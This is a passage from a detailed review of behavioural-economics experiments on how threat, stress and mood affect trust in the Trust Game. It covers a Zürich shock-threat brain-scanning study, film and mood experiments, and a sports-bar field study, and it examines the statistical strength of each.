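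The lottery did not match the Trust Game exactly. Participants knew that the lottery had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of returning more than they invested, but they had to guess how trustees would behave. Money put into the lottery also benefited nobody else, so the formula for the investor's decision loses the term for the trustee's gain and keeps only the expected return (b) and the price of uncertainty (k). Kindness may be one reason participants put more into the Trust Game than into the lottery.

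### Sending and investing fell together

The table shows the averages for the two decisions and how each measure changed under threat.

| | Trust Game | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount put in, francs | 15.37 | 12.67 |
| Change under threat, francs | −1.10 | −0.93 |
| Change as a share of the 24 francs | −4.6% | −3.9% |
| Participants who put in less under threat | 71% | 73% |
| Change in skin conductance, standardised units | +0.53 | +0.50 |
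| Change in decision time, seconds | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, confirmed that the threat aroused people. Under threat, they put in about 7 per cent less than usual in both tasks. The drop was small but fairly consistent across participants.

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether the fall in sending differed from the fall in lottery investment and found no sign that it did (F = 0.122, p = 0.7). If the threat affected both decisions equally, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 70 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent range implied by the published figures runs from a fall in sending 0.6 francs smaller than the fall in investment to one 0.9 francs larger. The experiment could therefore have missed an extra effect on trust almost as large as the whole effect on the lottery.

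The researchers considered whether the threat simply distracted people. Distraction usually slows decisions, but participants decided slightly faster under threat, and the amounts they chose did not become more erratic.

It is less clear which emotion was responsible. When the researchers asked afterwards how the threat blocks had felt, 39 of the 41 participants described some unpleasant arousal. Of the participants, 27 said they had felt tense, stressed or surprised, 25 said angry or annoyed, and only 11 said scared, nervous, helpless or sad. The fall in sending fits Myers and Tingley's view that anxiety reduces trust by making people less certain, but because so many participants reported anger or annoyance, the experiment does not isolate the effect of anxiety.

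The result also complicates the evidence on awareness. The effects of anger on rated trust and of disgust on sending disappeared when people knew where their feelings came from. Participants with an electrode on their hand almost certainly knew what was making them tense, yet they still sent less. A continuing threat may be harder to set aside than the after-effect of a film, or the threat may not work by making people mistake a feeling for their reaction to the partner. Participants also put less money into the lottery under threat, which favours the second explanation because the lottery had no partner to misjudge.

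### Expecting a shock and having just felt one

Participants in threat blocks were also receiving painful shocks, and pain might itself make people withhold money. To separate the two, Engelmann and colleagues fitted a regression to all 3,427 decisions. In simplified form it is:

amount = constant + β₁ × threat + β₂ × game + β₃ × recent shock + other terms + error

Threat is 1 in a strong block and −1 in a weak one. Recent shock is 1 if an unpredictable pulse came in the five seconds before the choice appeared or while the participant was choosing, and −1 otherwise. Because these pulses came at random, only some decisions in strong blocks closely followed one, so the regression can estimate the two effects separately. The other terms account for the reminder pulses and allow the effect of a recent shock to be larger in strong blocks, where the shocks hurt.

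In the fullest version of the model, the threat coefficient β₁ was −0.66. The threat variable runs from −1 to 1, so this corresponds to a fall of about 1.3 francs in the amount sent. A recent unpredictable shock changed the amount by only about 0.03 francs. A reminder pulse in a threat block seemed to lower it by a little over a third of a franc, but that could easily be chance. The conclusions were the same when the researchers replaced the five-second window with windows of one to ten seconds.

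Expecting a shock therefore explains the fall better than the pain of the latest shock does. But the analysis cannot fully separate expectation from the experience of pain, because every threat block began with a strong pulse that was always fresh in participants' memory.

### A general retreat, or two different effects

The simplest explanation for the behaviour is that people under threat put less money into anything uncertain, whether or not another person is involved. A rise in k would produce both falls. The change in sending would then be weak evidence that they trust the trustee less.

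Engelmann and colleagues use the brain scans to argue for a different interpretation. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate roughly where the brain is more active. The researchers had decided in advance to examine the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that people use when working out what others think or intend. An investor has reason to do this because the return depends on how the trustee reacts. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, describe an earlier scanning study that made a similar comparison. Players who consistently trusted showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, another region used for understanding other people's thoughts, when their partner was a person rather than a computer.

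In the Zürich experiment, the left temporoparietal junction was more active in trust rounds than in lottery rounds. The threat reduced its activity in the trust rounds but had no detectable effect in the lottery rounds. Activity fell in 78 per cent of participants when they sent money, compared with 44 per cent when they invested in the lottery. Only in the trust rounds, the threat also made activity in this region rise and fall less closely with activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and in judging whether faces look trustworthy.

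The researchers conclude that investors send less under threat because it disrupts their ability to imagine how the trustee will respond and how betrayal would feel. The falls in sending and investment would then have different causes, despite their similar size. As further evidence, they note that the two falls were only weakly correlated across participants (r = 0.23), so the people who cut their sending most were not consistently the ones who cut their investment most.

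That correlation is weak evidence because, with 41 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Each person's fall was also small compared with the amounts used to calculate it, so random variation in their choices could have hidden a common cause.

A larger difficulty is that the threat also changed activity in several brain regions during both tasks, including parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in valuing options. If this general effect explains why people invested less in the lottery, and a loss of mind-reading reduced sending further, then sending should have fallen noticeably more than investment. The two could have fallen equally if the general effect was weaker in the Trust Game by about as much as the loss of mind-reading added, which is possible but would be a coincidence. It is also not obvious that thinking less about the trustee makes people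 send less, since an investor who stops imagining betrayal might send more.

Even when people make similar decisions, brain scans can show that they reached them in different ways. The researchers note that similar behaviour also makes the scans easier to interpret, because different choices cannot explain the differences in brain activity. But scans alone cannot show that a change in activity caused a change in the decision.

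In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Anticipatory Anxiety Disrupts Neural Valuation during Risky Choice*, Engelmann, Meyer and colleagues (2015) had 33 men choose between 50–50 lotteries and sure outcomes under the same kind of threat. Regions that normally track how attractive a lottery is did so less closely under threat, while the insula responded more to unattractive lotteries. Yet the men accepted lotteries just as often, and when they faced the same lottery with and without the threat, they made the same choice 89 per cent of the time. A threat can evidently change how the brain responds to a choice without changing the choice. Likewise, the lower activity in the temporoparietal junction in the 2019 study may not have reduced the amount sent.

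The sample of 41 was large enough to detect an average change within people, but small for linking differences between people's brains to differences in their behaviour. In one such link, participants whose left temporoparietal junction was more strongly connected to a neighbouring region on the other side of the brain sent more money when there was no threat. This relationship disappeared under threat. The finding needs to be repeated in a larger sample before anyone relies on it heavily.

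### Later evidence on threat and stress

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 experiment directly, but later studies bear on both readings. Sambrano, Lormestoire and colleagues (2022), in *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, tested the general retreat from uncertainty. The 51 people in their analysis chose repeatedly between a certain $5 and a lottery, in alternating safe and threatening blocks. In some lotteries they knew the chance of winning, and in others they knew only a range. The researchers modelled the value of a lottery as

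value = (p − βA/2) × v^α

where v is the prize, p is the chance of winning (the middle of the range if it is hidden) and A is the share of the odds that is hidden. A larger β means a stronger dislike of unknown odds, and an α below 1 means a dislike of risk.

Participants reported much more anxiety under threat (50 out of 100, compared with 13 without it), but α, which measures attitudes to risk, was 0.72 in both conditions. β, which measures attitudes to unknown odds, rose from 0.45 to 0.50, which could be chance. For a lottery with p at 50 per cent and half the odds hidden, that rise would lower the chance that people acted on from about 39 per cent to 37.5 per cent. The data were 5.7 times as likely if threat had no effect on attitudes to risk as if it had one, but for attitudes to unknown odds the ratio was only 1.9.

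This weakens the case that threat makes people avoid uncertainty in general, though the procedures differed in ways that might matter. Sambrano and her co-authors used uncomfortable rather than painful shocks and gave seven in the whole session. The Zürich participants received about 28 strong pulses during the decisions the researchers analysed. They also chose among five amounts, which can reveal small changes that a choice between two options would miss.

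Other evidence shows trust and risk-taking falling together. PsyPost (2021) reports on five studies by researchers in Düsseldorf, with 159 women and 55 men. Women exposed to the smell of anxious people's sweat trusted less and took fewer risks.

Experiments on acute stress, by contrast, suggest that stress can affect gambling and trust differently. Participants usually give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stern judges, which produces a slower hormonal response than the threat of a shock does. *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making* describes matched gambling and trust games in which stressed participants gambled more money but entrusted less to partners, a pattern that a general avoidance of uncertainty cannot explain. But Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, combined 23 studies of stress and economic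 games, with 2,197 participants, and found almost no average effect on generous or cooperative behaviour.

Threat can help people cooperate. In *Anticipatory threat mitigates the breakdown of group cooperation*, Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022) put 105 people into groups of three. Each member could contribute money to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the group. Contributions usually decline over repeated rounds, but they declined less when the whole group was under threat of shock. This effect appeared in the first block of ten rounds but not in the second.

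This does not directly contradict the fall in sending. Each unit contributed to the pool returns exactly half a unit to the contributor in that round, whatever the others do, so the immediate loss is certain. People who had become more averse to risk would therefore have no reason to contribute less in a single round. The group members also faced the threat together, unlike the Zürich investors, who faced it alone, and shared danger may make people feel closer to one another.

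Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026) raise a different kind of challenge to the mind-reading account in *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*. People who had experienced more stress over their lives trusted less at first but distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy partners more sharply. This is a correlation, and lifetime stress is very different from a 39-second threat. But the finding still shows that low trust can go with reading partners well, so a fall in sending does not by itself mean that investors have become worse at reading them.

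## Happy and sad films before the game

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether investors send more after a happy film than after a sad one. They might be expected to send more, because people in a good mood tend to like strangers more and help them more readily. Jones and George (1998, quoted in Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) proposed that a good mood leads people to see others through "rose-colored glasses", while a bad mood makes others seem less trustworthy than they are.

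### Early results

Capra (2004) ran an early test in *Mood-Driven Behavior in Strategic Interactions*. Later authors describe its findings differently. Some cite it as evidence that a good mood makes people more trusting, but Lane (2017), in *How does happiness relate to economic behaviour?*, reports that happy and sad investors behaved alike and that the sample was small. Lane also lists the experiment among those in which happiness made people less selfish.

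These descriptions may be compatible. A good mood could make people give more money away without making them more confident of getting any back. In the formula for the investor's decision, the value placed on the partner's money (a) would rise while the expected return (b) stayed the same. Investors should then send a little more, but a small experiment could easily miss the change.

*An Examination of the Relationship Between Positive Mood and Trust*, Lount's 2007 doctoral dissertation, reports that in a 2005 experiment by Lount and Murnighan, happy investors sent more than neutral or sad ones, who did not differ from each other. According to a summary from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reprinted in the blog post *Does happiness or sadness make us better negotiators?* (2011), investors wrote about a happy or a sad experience before deciding how much of $10 to send. The happy investors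 sent $6.76 on average and the sad ones $5.58, and 53 per cent of the happy investors sent everything, compared with 21 per cent of the sad ones.

If sad investors sent about as much as neutral ones, the gap between happy and sad investors came from happiness raising the amount sent. That would not support the summary's conclusion that sadness reduces trust.

### Films and the three games

The students at Sabancı University played Cox's control games as well as the Trust Game, so Çıbık could separate trust from kindness. In the thesis, Çıbık predicted that sad people would trust more than neutral people and happy people would trust less, the reverse of the rose-colored view.

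The 76 students whose games Çıbık analysed started each Trust Game with 10 lira. They played every game in both roles, and afterwards the experimenter paid them for one randomly chosen decision. The table gives the averages.

| Average, in lira | Neutral films | Happy films | Sad films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 18 | 24 | 34 |
| Sent in the Trust Game | 3.94 | 3.92 | 5.38 |
| Sent when nothing could come back | 1.33 | 2.17 | 2.56 |
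| Due to trust | 2.61 | 1.75 | 2.82 |
| Returned in the Trust Game | 3.78 | 3.87 | 8.29 |
| Given when the partner had made no choice | 3.89 | 4.33 | 9.23 |
| Due to reciprocity | −0.11 | −0.46 | −0.94 |

Happy and neutral investors sent almost exactly the same amount. Sad investors sent 1.44 lira more than neutral ones, but they also sent 1.23 lira more when the trustee could not return anything, so only about 0.2 lira of the difference could reflect greater trust. Sadness seems to have made people more generous, perhaps because doing good helps sad people feel better, as Çıbık suggests.

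Even the extra sending by sad investors is uncertain. It was statistically significant in a one-tailed t-test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.046), but not in a two-tailed rank test (p = 0.34). Çıbık also showed one kind of film per session and let students choose their session. The students who saw the sad films spent about a third more each month than those who saw the neutral ones, and students with higher monthly spending also sent more in the game. After Çıbık controlled for spending, age, sex and the order of the games, the difference in sending shrank to 1.06 lira and was no longer statistically significant.

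The trustees showed a similar pattern. Sad trustees returned about 1.54 lira for each lira sent, while happy and neutral ones returned just under one. But sad trustees gave just as much when their partner had made no choice, so they were not repaying a favour. Çıbık found no sign of reciprocity in any of the three moods. The sad trustees were replying to investors who had also watched sad films, which complicates the comparison. *Your morals might be your moods*, a gift-exchange experiment by Kirchsteiger, Rigotti and Rustichini, avoids this problem by showing films only to the second players.

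### Happy people who played the Trust Game first

Çıbık nevertheless concludes that happy people trust less than people in a neutral mood. This finding comes only from the 46 students who played the Trust Game and its controls before any other game. The other 30 began with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Looking at the first group separately is reasonable because the effect of the films may fade while people play other games.

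Among those who played the Trust Game first, the part of the amount sent that was due to trust averaged 3.13 lira in the neutral group and 1.38 in the happy group. This gap of 1.75 lira is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The one-tailed t-test gave p = 0.069, which counts as significant only because Çıbık used a 10 per cent threshold. A two-tailed test would give about 0.14, and the rank test gave 0.20. The raw amount sent did not differ detectably between the two groups.

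The restriction also leaves very few people. The fractions in the averages imply that 8 neutral and 16 happy students played the Trust Game first, so the true effect of the happy films could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4.1 lira to a rise of 0.6. Among the other 10 neutral and 8 happy students, the amount due to trust was slightly higher in the happy group, at about 2.5 lira compared with 2.2 in the neutral group. Either a fading mood or chance could explain this reversal. The table containing the result compares the three moods in pairs on six measures, 18 comparisons in all. At a 10 per cent threshold, one or two would probably pass even if mood had no effect.

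The happy films also aroused more disgust and scorn than the neutral ones. They included a scene in which a woman mistakes semen for hair gel. In other experiments, inducing disgust reduced how much people sent, so disgust could explain some of the gap, if the gap is real.

A master's thesis also deserves less weight than a published study, because it has usually had less outside scrutiny. At least one figure in the table with the happiness result is wrong. The table lists the trust component for sad students who played first as 2.82 lira, but the averages beside it, 5.36 and 3.00, differ by 2.36. The error does not affect the comparison between happy and neutral students, but a reviewer might have caught it. The thesis gives stronger evidence that happiness has no large, simple effect on sending than that it lowers trust.

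### Three accounts of a good mood

The rose-colored view is one of the mood congruency theories, which hold that a feeling brings similar thoughts to mind. Someone in a good mood recalls pleasant experiences more easily and so expects kindness from a stranger. This raises b in the investor's formula, whoever the partner is.

The psychologist Joseph Forgas has tested this idea for decades. In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, he describes an experiment at Stanford University in which researchers filmed students in conversation. The next day, they hypnotised the students into a good or bad mood and asked them to watch the film and note each skilled or clumsy thing that anyone did. Students in a good mood noticed more skilled behaviour, while those in a bad mood noticed more clumsy behaviour.

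A second account holds that people in a good mood think less carefully and rely more on first impressions and stereotypes. Lount describes a 1994 study by Bodenhausen, Kramer and Susser in which students judged whether a fellow student was guilty of cheating or assault. Happy students were more likely to assume guilt when the accusation matched a stereotype, such as an athlete accused of cheating. The effect disappeared when they expected to have to justify their judgement, which suggests that happy people can think carefully when they have a reason to. In a study by Hertel and colleagues, a good mood made people more likely to do what they expected others to do, whether that was cooperating or competing.

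The difference between the two accounts can be written as

b = b₀ + m + wc

where b₀ is the return an investor would normally expect, m is any general lift from mood, c is what the available cue suggests about the partner (positive or negative), and w is the weight the investor gives to that cue. Mood congruency says that a good mood raises m. The first-impressions account says that it raises w, so happy investors should send more to partners who seem trustworthy and less to those who do not.

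The third account, mood maintenance, concerns the investor's own feelings rather than the partner. People who feel good want to stay that way, so they avoid gambles that might spoil their mood. This would raise k, which measures how strongly uncertainty deters investors, and make them send less.

### Good mood and the partner's reputation

Lount designed an experiment to distinguish the first two accounts. The 134 undergraduates first filled in a questionnaire about how bad they would feel after acts such as shoplifting or revealing a secret. They then watched three minutes of either the comedy *Mrs. Doubtfire* or a film on the history of golf. Before deciding how much of $10 to send, they saw their partner's supposed score on the same questionnaire, either 85 per cent or 41 per cent. The partners did not exist, and only a few participants, chosen by lottery, received what they had earned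 in the game.

In a later experiment, participants saw no score. Some decided alone and sent money to another individual, while others decided in groups of three and sent money to another group. Earlier research had shown that people expect groups to be more competitive and less trustworthy than individuals, so Lount treated the other group as a cue for distrust. The table shows the results of both experiments.

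| Average sent, in dollars | Good mood | Neutral mood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a partner with a high score | 7.09 | 5.85 | +1.24 |
| To a partner with a low score | 3.66 | 4.73 | −1.07 |
| One individual to another | 7.65 | 6.09 | +1.56 |
| One group to another | 4.50 | 5.86 | −1.36 |

In the first experiment, a high score raised the amount sent by $3.43 among happy investors but by only $1.12 among neutral ones. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, a good mood made almost no difference to the amount sent. These results fit a rise in w but don't support a rise in m. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Happy groups sent $3.15 less than happy individuals, while neutral groups sent only 23 cents less than neutral individuals.

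In both experiments, the effect of mood differed significantly between the two kinds of partner, but none of the four differences in the table was statistically significant on its own. The evidence that a good mood changes how investors respond to cues is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rise or fall with any particular partner.

Lount found a similar pattern in judgements of faces. Participants wrote about a happy event or a typical day, then rated how much they would trust a man whose computer-generated face had either round, open eyes (the trustworthy face) or narrow ones (the untrustworthy face). On a 9-point scale, happy participants rated the trustworthy face higher than neutral participants did (5.49 against 5.06) and the untrustworthy face lower (4.07 against 4.61).

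Forgas and East, by contrast, found that participants who had received good feedback on an earlier task judged actors' facial expressions to be more genuine than did those who had received bad feedback, whether the expression was positive, neutral or negative. The two experiments asked different questions, since an untrustworthy person's scowl can be genuine. Forgas and East also compared good moods with bad ones, while Lount compared good moods with neutral ones. Even so, the conflict suggests that mood changes more than the weight people give to cues.

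### Whether happy people think less

Lount's explanation implies that happy people decide more quickly or with less effort, but the first two experiments showed no sign of this. Happy investors took about as long as neutral ones to decide how much to send, and happy participants were no more certain of their ratings of the faces. Lount argues that these were crude measures and that most people make such decisions quickly anyway. That may be true, but these experiments still don't directly support the explanation.

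The published version, *The impact of positive mood on trust in interpersonal and intergroup interactions* (Lount, 2010), has five experiments instead of the dissertation's four. Science 2.0's *Happy People Are Less Trusting People* describes one in which people in a neutral mood had to remember a number while they judged untrustworthy faces. They rated the faces as even less trustworthy, much as happy people had done. One would expect this if a good mood and a memory task both leave less attention for careful judgement. But the two effects could have different causes, and people who are trying to remember a number may simply judge strangers more harshly.

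Lount also considers mood maintenance, which could explain why happy investors sent less to partners with low scores, since they had a good mood to lose. But Lount objects that it cannot explain why they sent more to partners with high scores, since this exposed them to a larger loss. The objection counts against mood maintenance as a complete explanation, but a combination of motives could still produce the pattern. A happy investor might be optimistic when the partner's score is high, because a loss seems unlikely, and protect the good mood when the score is low. An experiment to rule this out would have to change the size of the possible loss while keeping the partner's reputation the same.

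### Pooled results and the size of the possible gain

Lount combined the two Trust Game experiments to get a more precise estimate. A good mood raised the amount sent by 0.47 standard deviations when the cue favoured trust and lowered it by 0.37 when the cue favoured distrust. Each estimate is based on just over 100 decisions, all from Lount's own experiments. The reported p-values, 0.01 and 0.03, are one-tailed. Doubling the second to make it two-tailed puts it just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

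The two effects have opposite signs and average out to nearly zero, so a review that averages many experiments on mood and sending could find no effect even if mood mattered in most of them. Lane does not calculate an average, but concludes that short-term happiness either increases trust or has no effect on it. The review covers only two experiments on induced mood and the amount sent, Capra's and one from 2015 by Mislin, Williams and Shaughnessy. It leaves out Lount's evidence that a good mood can also reduce sending.

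The first-impressions account might also explain why experiments with anonymous partners have produced conflicting results. Lount argues that people usually lean towards trust with one other individual, as shown by investors who send slightly more than half their money. A good mood should strengthen that tendency. At Sabancı University, however, neutral investors sent only 39 per cent, so the tendency there may have been weaker. But unless researchers measure what people expect of strangers before inducing a mood, this reasoning can explain a rise, a fall or no change.

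The size of the potential gain may be another reason for the disagreement. Lane reports that in an experiment by Mislin and colleagues, happy investors trusted more than neutral ones when the potential gains from trusting were low, but not when they were high. A large possible gain may persuade most investors to send money whatever their mood, while a cheerful mood can tip the decision when the gain is small. If so, researchers who use the usual multiplier of three may miss an effect they would find with a smaller one.

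## Sports fans whose mood rose and fell during a match

In *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020) followed the same people through a live American football match as their mood rose and fell with the play. The laboratory experiments had to compare different people because a film usually puts each participant in a single mood.

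The researchers recruited 64 adults from a pool of volunteers that the broadcaster NBC Sports keeps for focus groups, and ran two sessions in sports bars in New York. The first group watched the Philadelphia Eagles beat the Dallas Cowboys 24–22 in December 2013. The second watched the Eagles lose 26–24 to the New Orleans Saints six days later. The participants' average age was 41, and only one was a student. NBC Sports funded the experiment and paid two of the researchers $5,000 each as consultants, but had no right to review the manuscript or limit what they published.

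### Fifteen rounds of decisions in one evening

Before the match and at commercial breaks during it, participants made the same four decisions on a tablet, about 15 times each. They chose how much of $40 to donate to a charity. They stated the most they would pay for a product such as a pair of headphones, and the most they would pay for a 50 per cent chance of winning $40. Finally, they played the Trust Game.

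Half the participants were investors, who started with $32 and could send $0, $8, $16, $24 or $32. The researchers tripled whatever they sent. The other half were trustees, who started with nothing. Under the strategy method, they stated how much they would return if they received $24, $48, $72 or $96. Nobody learned what a partner had done, so an investor who changed the amount sent could not have been reacting to good or bad treatment. At the end, the researchers paid for one decision from one moment of the evening, which a computer picked.

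After each set of decisions, participants rated how they felt, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and estimated their team's chance of winning. Of the 64 participants, 52 changed their happiness rating at least once. Choices in the Trust Game were more stable. Sixteen of the 32 investors sent the same amount all evening, but 25 of the 32 trustees changed at least one of their planned returns.

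### Using the match to isolate mood

The simplest analysis compares how much the same investor sends at happier and less happy moments. But something else, such as an email with good news about money, could change both mood and sending. Participants also rated their mood after making their decisions, so a generous choice could have made someone happier rather than the other way round.

Economists deal with such problems by using an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) gives an example from American schools. Pupils could leave at 16, and those born early in the year reached that age in a lower grade. Men born in the first quarter therefore had about a tenth of a year less schooling on average, and they earned slightly less.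 If the date of birth affects pay only through schooling, dividing the gap in pay by the gap in schooling gives the value of a year at school, about 10 per cent of earnings.

In the sports bar, the instrument was the chance that a participant's preferred team would win. The play on the field changes this chance, and an investor's preferences about money do not. The estimate is again a ratio:

effect of happiness on sending = (change in sending per point of win chance) ÷ (change in happiness per point of win chance)

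Kessler and colleagues measured the win chance using a running forecast from a sports statistics website and each participant's own estimate. A rise of 10 percentage points in the website's forecast went with a rise of 0.10 points in happiness, and the same rise in a participant's estimate went with a rise of 0.19 points. Three participants had no preferred team, so the analysis covers the other 61.

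The method is valid only if the match affects money decisions through happiness alone. Betting would violate this condition, because a fan with money on the Eagles gets richer as well as happier when they score, but all the participants said they had not bet. Excitement and surprise are harder to rule out, since a close match can produce both.

### The effect on the amount sent

The table shows how much more investors sent for each extra point of happiness. The standard error is how far an estimate would typically miss the true value by chance.

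| Method | Share of the $32 | Standard error | In dollars | 95% range, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, no instrument | 0.0265 | 0.0141 | 0.85 | −0.04 to 1.73 |
| Website's forecast as instrument | 0.0360 | 0.0350 | 1.15 | −1.04 to 3.35 |
| Participant's own estimate as instrument | 0.0667 | 0.0338 | 2.13 | 0.01 to 4.25 |

Investors could only change the amount they sent in steps of $8, so an average rise of $1.15 is equivalent to about one investor in seven moving up a step. For most of the evening, the match changed fans' happiness by less than a full point. Based on the website's figures, fans became about half a point happier when their team went from an even chance of winning to certain victory, which would raise the amount sent by about 60 cents.

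All three estimates are positive, but only the last is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Kessler and colleagues treat the website's forecast as their main instrument and consider it the most conservative. With that instrument, the effect could easily be zero. They conclude that happiness affects charitable giving "and perhaps trust".

The significant estimate has the weaker claim to be causal because it relies on participants' own forecasts. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that passing optimism, unrelated to the match, could make someone rate the team's chances higher, feel happier and decide differently about money. This is a particular problem for the Trust Game, because the amount an investor sends depends on what they expect of a stranger. Someone who feels more hopeful about the Eagles may feel more hopeful about the trustee too. Happiness might also raise the forecast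 directly, in which case the supposed instrument would be partly a result of mood.

The estimate is also only just significant, at 1.97 times its standard error when the usual threshold is 1.96. That threshold assumes a large sample. With about 30 investors, a common correction raises it to about 2.04, and the estimate is then not significant. When Kessler and colleagues varied the analysis, the estimate was still significant if they added the happiness of fellow fans or replaced happiness with an index of positive emotion. It was not significant at 5 per cent if they dropped the adjustment for the quarter of the match, or if they controlled for surprise and excitement, which lowered the estimate from 0.0667 to 0.0574. The last check is not decisive, because the match affects surprise and excitement as well as happiness, and the three tend to move together.

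The estimate and its standard error are also unreliable if the instrument only weakly affects happiness, because the ratio then has a small and uncertain denominator. Economists measure the strength of this link with the F statistic, which with one instrument is the estimated link divided by its standard error, squared. The published figures imply an F of about 13 for the website's forecast and 30 for participants' own estimates. Both values come from investors and trustees together, so those for investors alone are probably lower.

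*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) shows that relying on the usual threshold of 1.96 without further evidence means assuming an average F above 142.6. Keane and Neal (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, find that when F is between 10 and 20, the direct comparison is quite likely to be closer to the truth than the instrumented estimate. The best guess from this experiment may therefore be the 85 cents in the first row. If happiness had no relationship with sending, an estimate at least that large would have about a 6 per cent chance of arising.

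Happiness ratings are imprecise, so the estimate of 85 cents may be too low. Angrist and Krueger explain that random error in measuring a cause pulls a direct comparison towards zero, and that a good instrument corrects for this. The instrumented estimates are larger, but chance or a flawed instrument could also explain this.

### A good mood as extra wealth

Kessler and colleagues also propose a model of why mood might change what people do with money. Each person cares about their own satisfaction and, to some extent, another person's:

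total = u(h, x) + β × u(h′, x′)

Here h and x are a person's mood and money, h′ and x′ are the other person's, and β is the weight the first person places on the other. An extra dollar adds less satisfaction for someone who already has more money. The important assumption is that it also adds less for someone in a better mood.

An invented example shows what follows for giving. Let u be the logarithm of h + x, with mood counted in dollars, and let a donor with $40 choose a donation c to someone who has nothing, with β at 0.25. The donor should stop where the last dollar is worth as much to keep as to give:

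1 ÷ (h + 40 − c) = 0.25 ÷ c, so c = (h + 40) ÷ 5

A donor whose mood is worth $0 gives $8. If the donor's mood improves by the equivalent of $10, the donation rises to $10 because the donor now gives up less satisfaction with each dollar, even though the recipient's need is the same.

A trustee has the same kind of choice, between keeping money and passing it to someone else. After a transfer of s, the trustee holds 3s and the investor holds 32 − s. With the same logarithms, the trustee's best return, as long as it is above zero, is

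r = [β(h + 3s) − (32 − s)] ÷ (1 + β)

In this example, a better mood raises r by the same amount at every s, so it lifts the return schedule without making it steeper. The schedule slopes upward in any mood, and that slope doesn't require gratitude for the transfer, since a trustee who dislikes inequality also returns more after receiving more.

The investor's choice is more complicated, because a good mood lowers the value of both the money sent and the money that might come back. Suppose an investor's best choice is to send some but not all of the $32. The investor gets some pleasure from the last dollar's benefit to the trustee, so sending that dollar must reduce the investor's satisfaction from their own money by the same amount. This reduction is the expected harm from trustees who return nothing, minus the expected benefit from those who return more than the investor sent.

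A good mood shrinks both the harm of losing and the benefit of winning. If mood works like wealth, it should matter most to an investor who is short of money, just as an extra $10 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The harm of losing therefore shrinks by a larger proportion than the benefit of winning, and sending the last dollar does the investor less net harm. The trustee's benefit is unchanged, so the investor sends more. Besides the assumption needed for giving and returning, this step assumes that people become less averse to risk as their mood improves.

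In the formula for the investor's decision, a good mood raises *a*, how much the investor values the partner's money, and lowers *k*, how strongly uncertainty discourages investing. The model leaves *b*, the expected return, unchanged, whereas in the rose-colored view a good mood raises it.

### The predictions and the data

The model predicts that all five amounts in the table will rise with happiness. Each figure is the change in an amount for each one-point increase in happiness, in percentage points of the largest amount possible. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

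| Decision | Direct comparison | Website's forecast | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | +1.3 | +4.1* | +4.4* |
| Price offered for a product | +1.0* | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Price offered for a gamble | +0.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Amount sent | +2.7 | +3.6 | +6.7* |
| Share returned | +1.1 | −2.6 | +2.6 |

The evidence is strongest for charitable giving. With either instrument, each additional point of happiness raised donations by $1.60 to $1.80 out of $40. Studies of European football found similar results. Hubers and Webbink (2024), in *Altruistic behavior and soccer*, surveyed Dutch men after Amsterdam's club won the national championship. Men who lived closer to the city were happier and more likely to donate, but distance made no difference among men with no interest in the sport. *Do fans' emotions influence charitable donations?* (2022) reports that home fans in German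 stadiums gave more to charity after their club won.

None of the sports bar estimates for risk is significant, and evidence from other studies conflicts. According to *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling*, people in New York City gambled more on the lottery when local teams did better than expected, which fits the model. But *Emotions and decisions in the real world* (Bhanot, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found some evidence of the opposite among 163 football fans. After their teams' matches, the fans played a game in which each puff of air made a virtual balloon more valuable but might burst it. Fans who felt worse took more risks in the researchers' preferred analysis, although other analyses of the same data found no clear effect. If bad moods do make people take more risks, the extra assumption behind the prediction for sending is wrong.

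The results for returns are the least encouraging for the model. A trustee's decision resembles a donor's, and the model's predictions for both rest on the same assumption. But none of the three estimates is significant, and the one that uses the researchers' preferred instrument is negative. Kessler and colleagues describe it as very close to zero, but it is about as large as the positive estimate beside it. For a trustee who received $48, the two estimates correspond to returning $1.26 less and $1.24 more. The data don't support the prediction, but they don't refute it either, because the estimates are uncertain enough to allow a modest rise.

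These figures average the shares that trustees would return across the four possible transfers. Kessler and colleagues say the results for each transfer were very similar, which gives no sign that happiness made the return schedule steeper. The design could not measure unconditional generosity at a transfer of zero, because trustees then had no money to give.

Fourteen of the 15 estimates in the table are positive, which Kessler and colleagues count in the model's favour. This support is weaker than it looks, partly because the same people made all the decisions within a few minutes of each other, so the estimates are not independent. Fans entered an amount of money for every decision, and if they simply entered larger numbers when cheerful, the pattern would look much the same. The model also allows mood to either raise or lower the value of money, and the researchers use the results to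 choose between the two, which is a weaker test than predicting the direction in advance.

With the website's forecast, donations rose by 4.1 points and sending by 3.6, so greater generosity could explain the whole rise in sending, if there was one. This comparison is rougher than Cox's game B, because donations went to a charity rather than to another fan in the bar and were not tripled. But it is consistent with the possibility, raised by Capra's experiment, that happiness makes people less selfish without making them more trusting.

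### What the bar adds and what it costs

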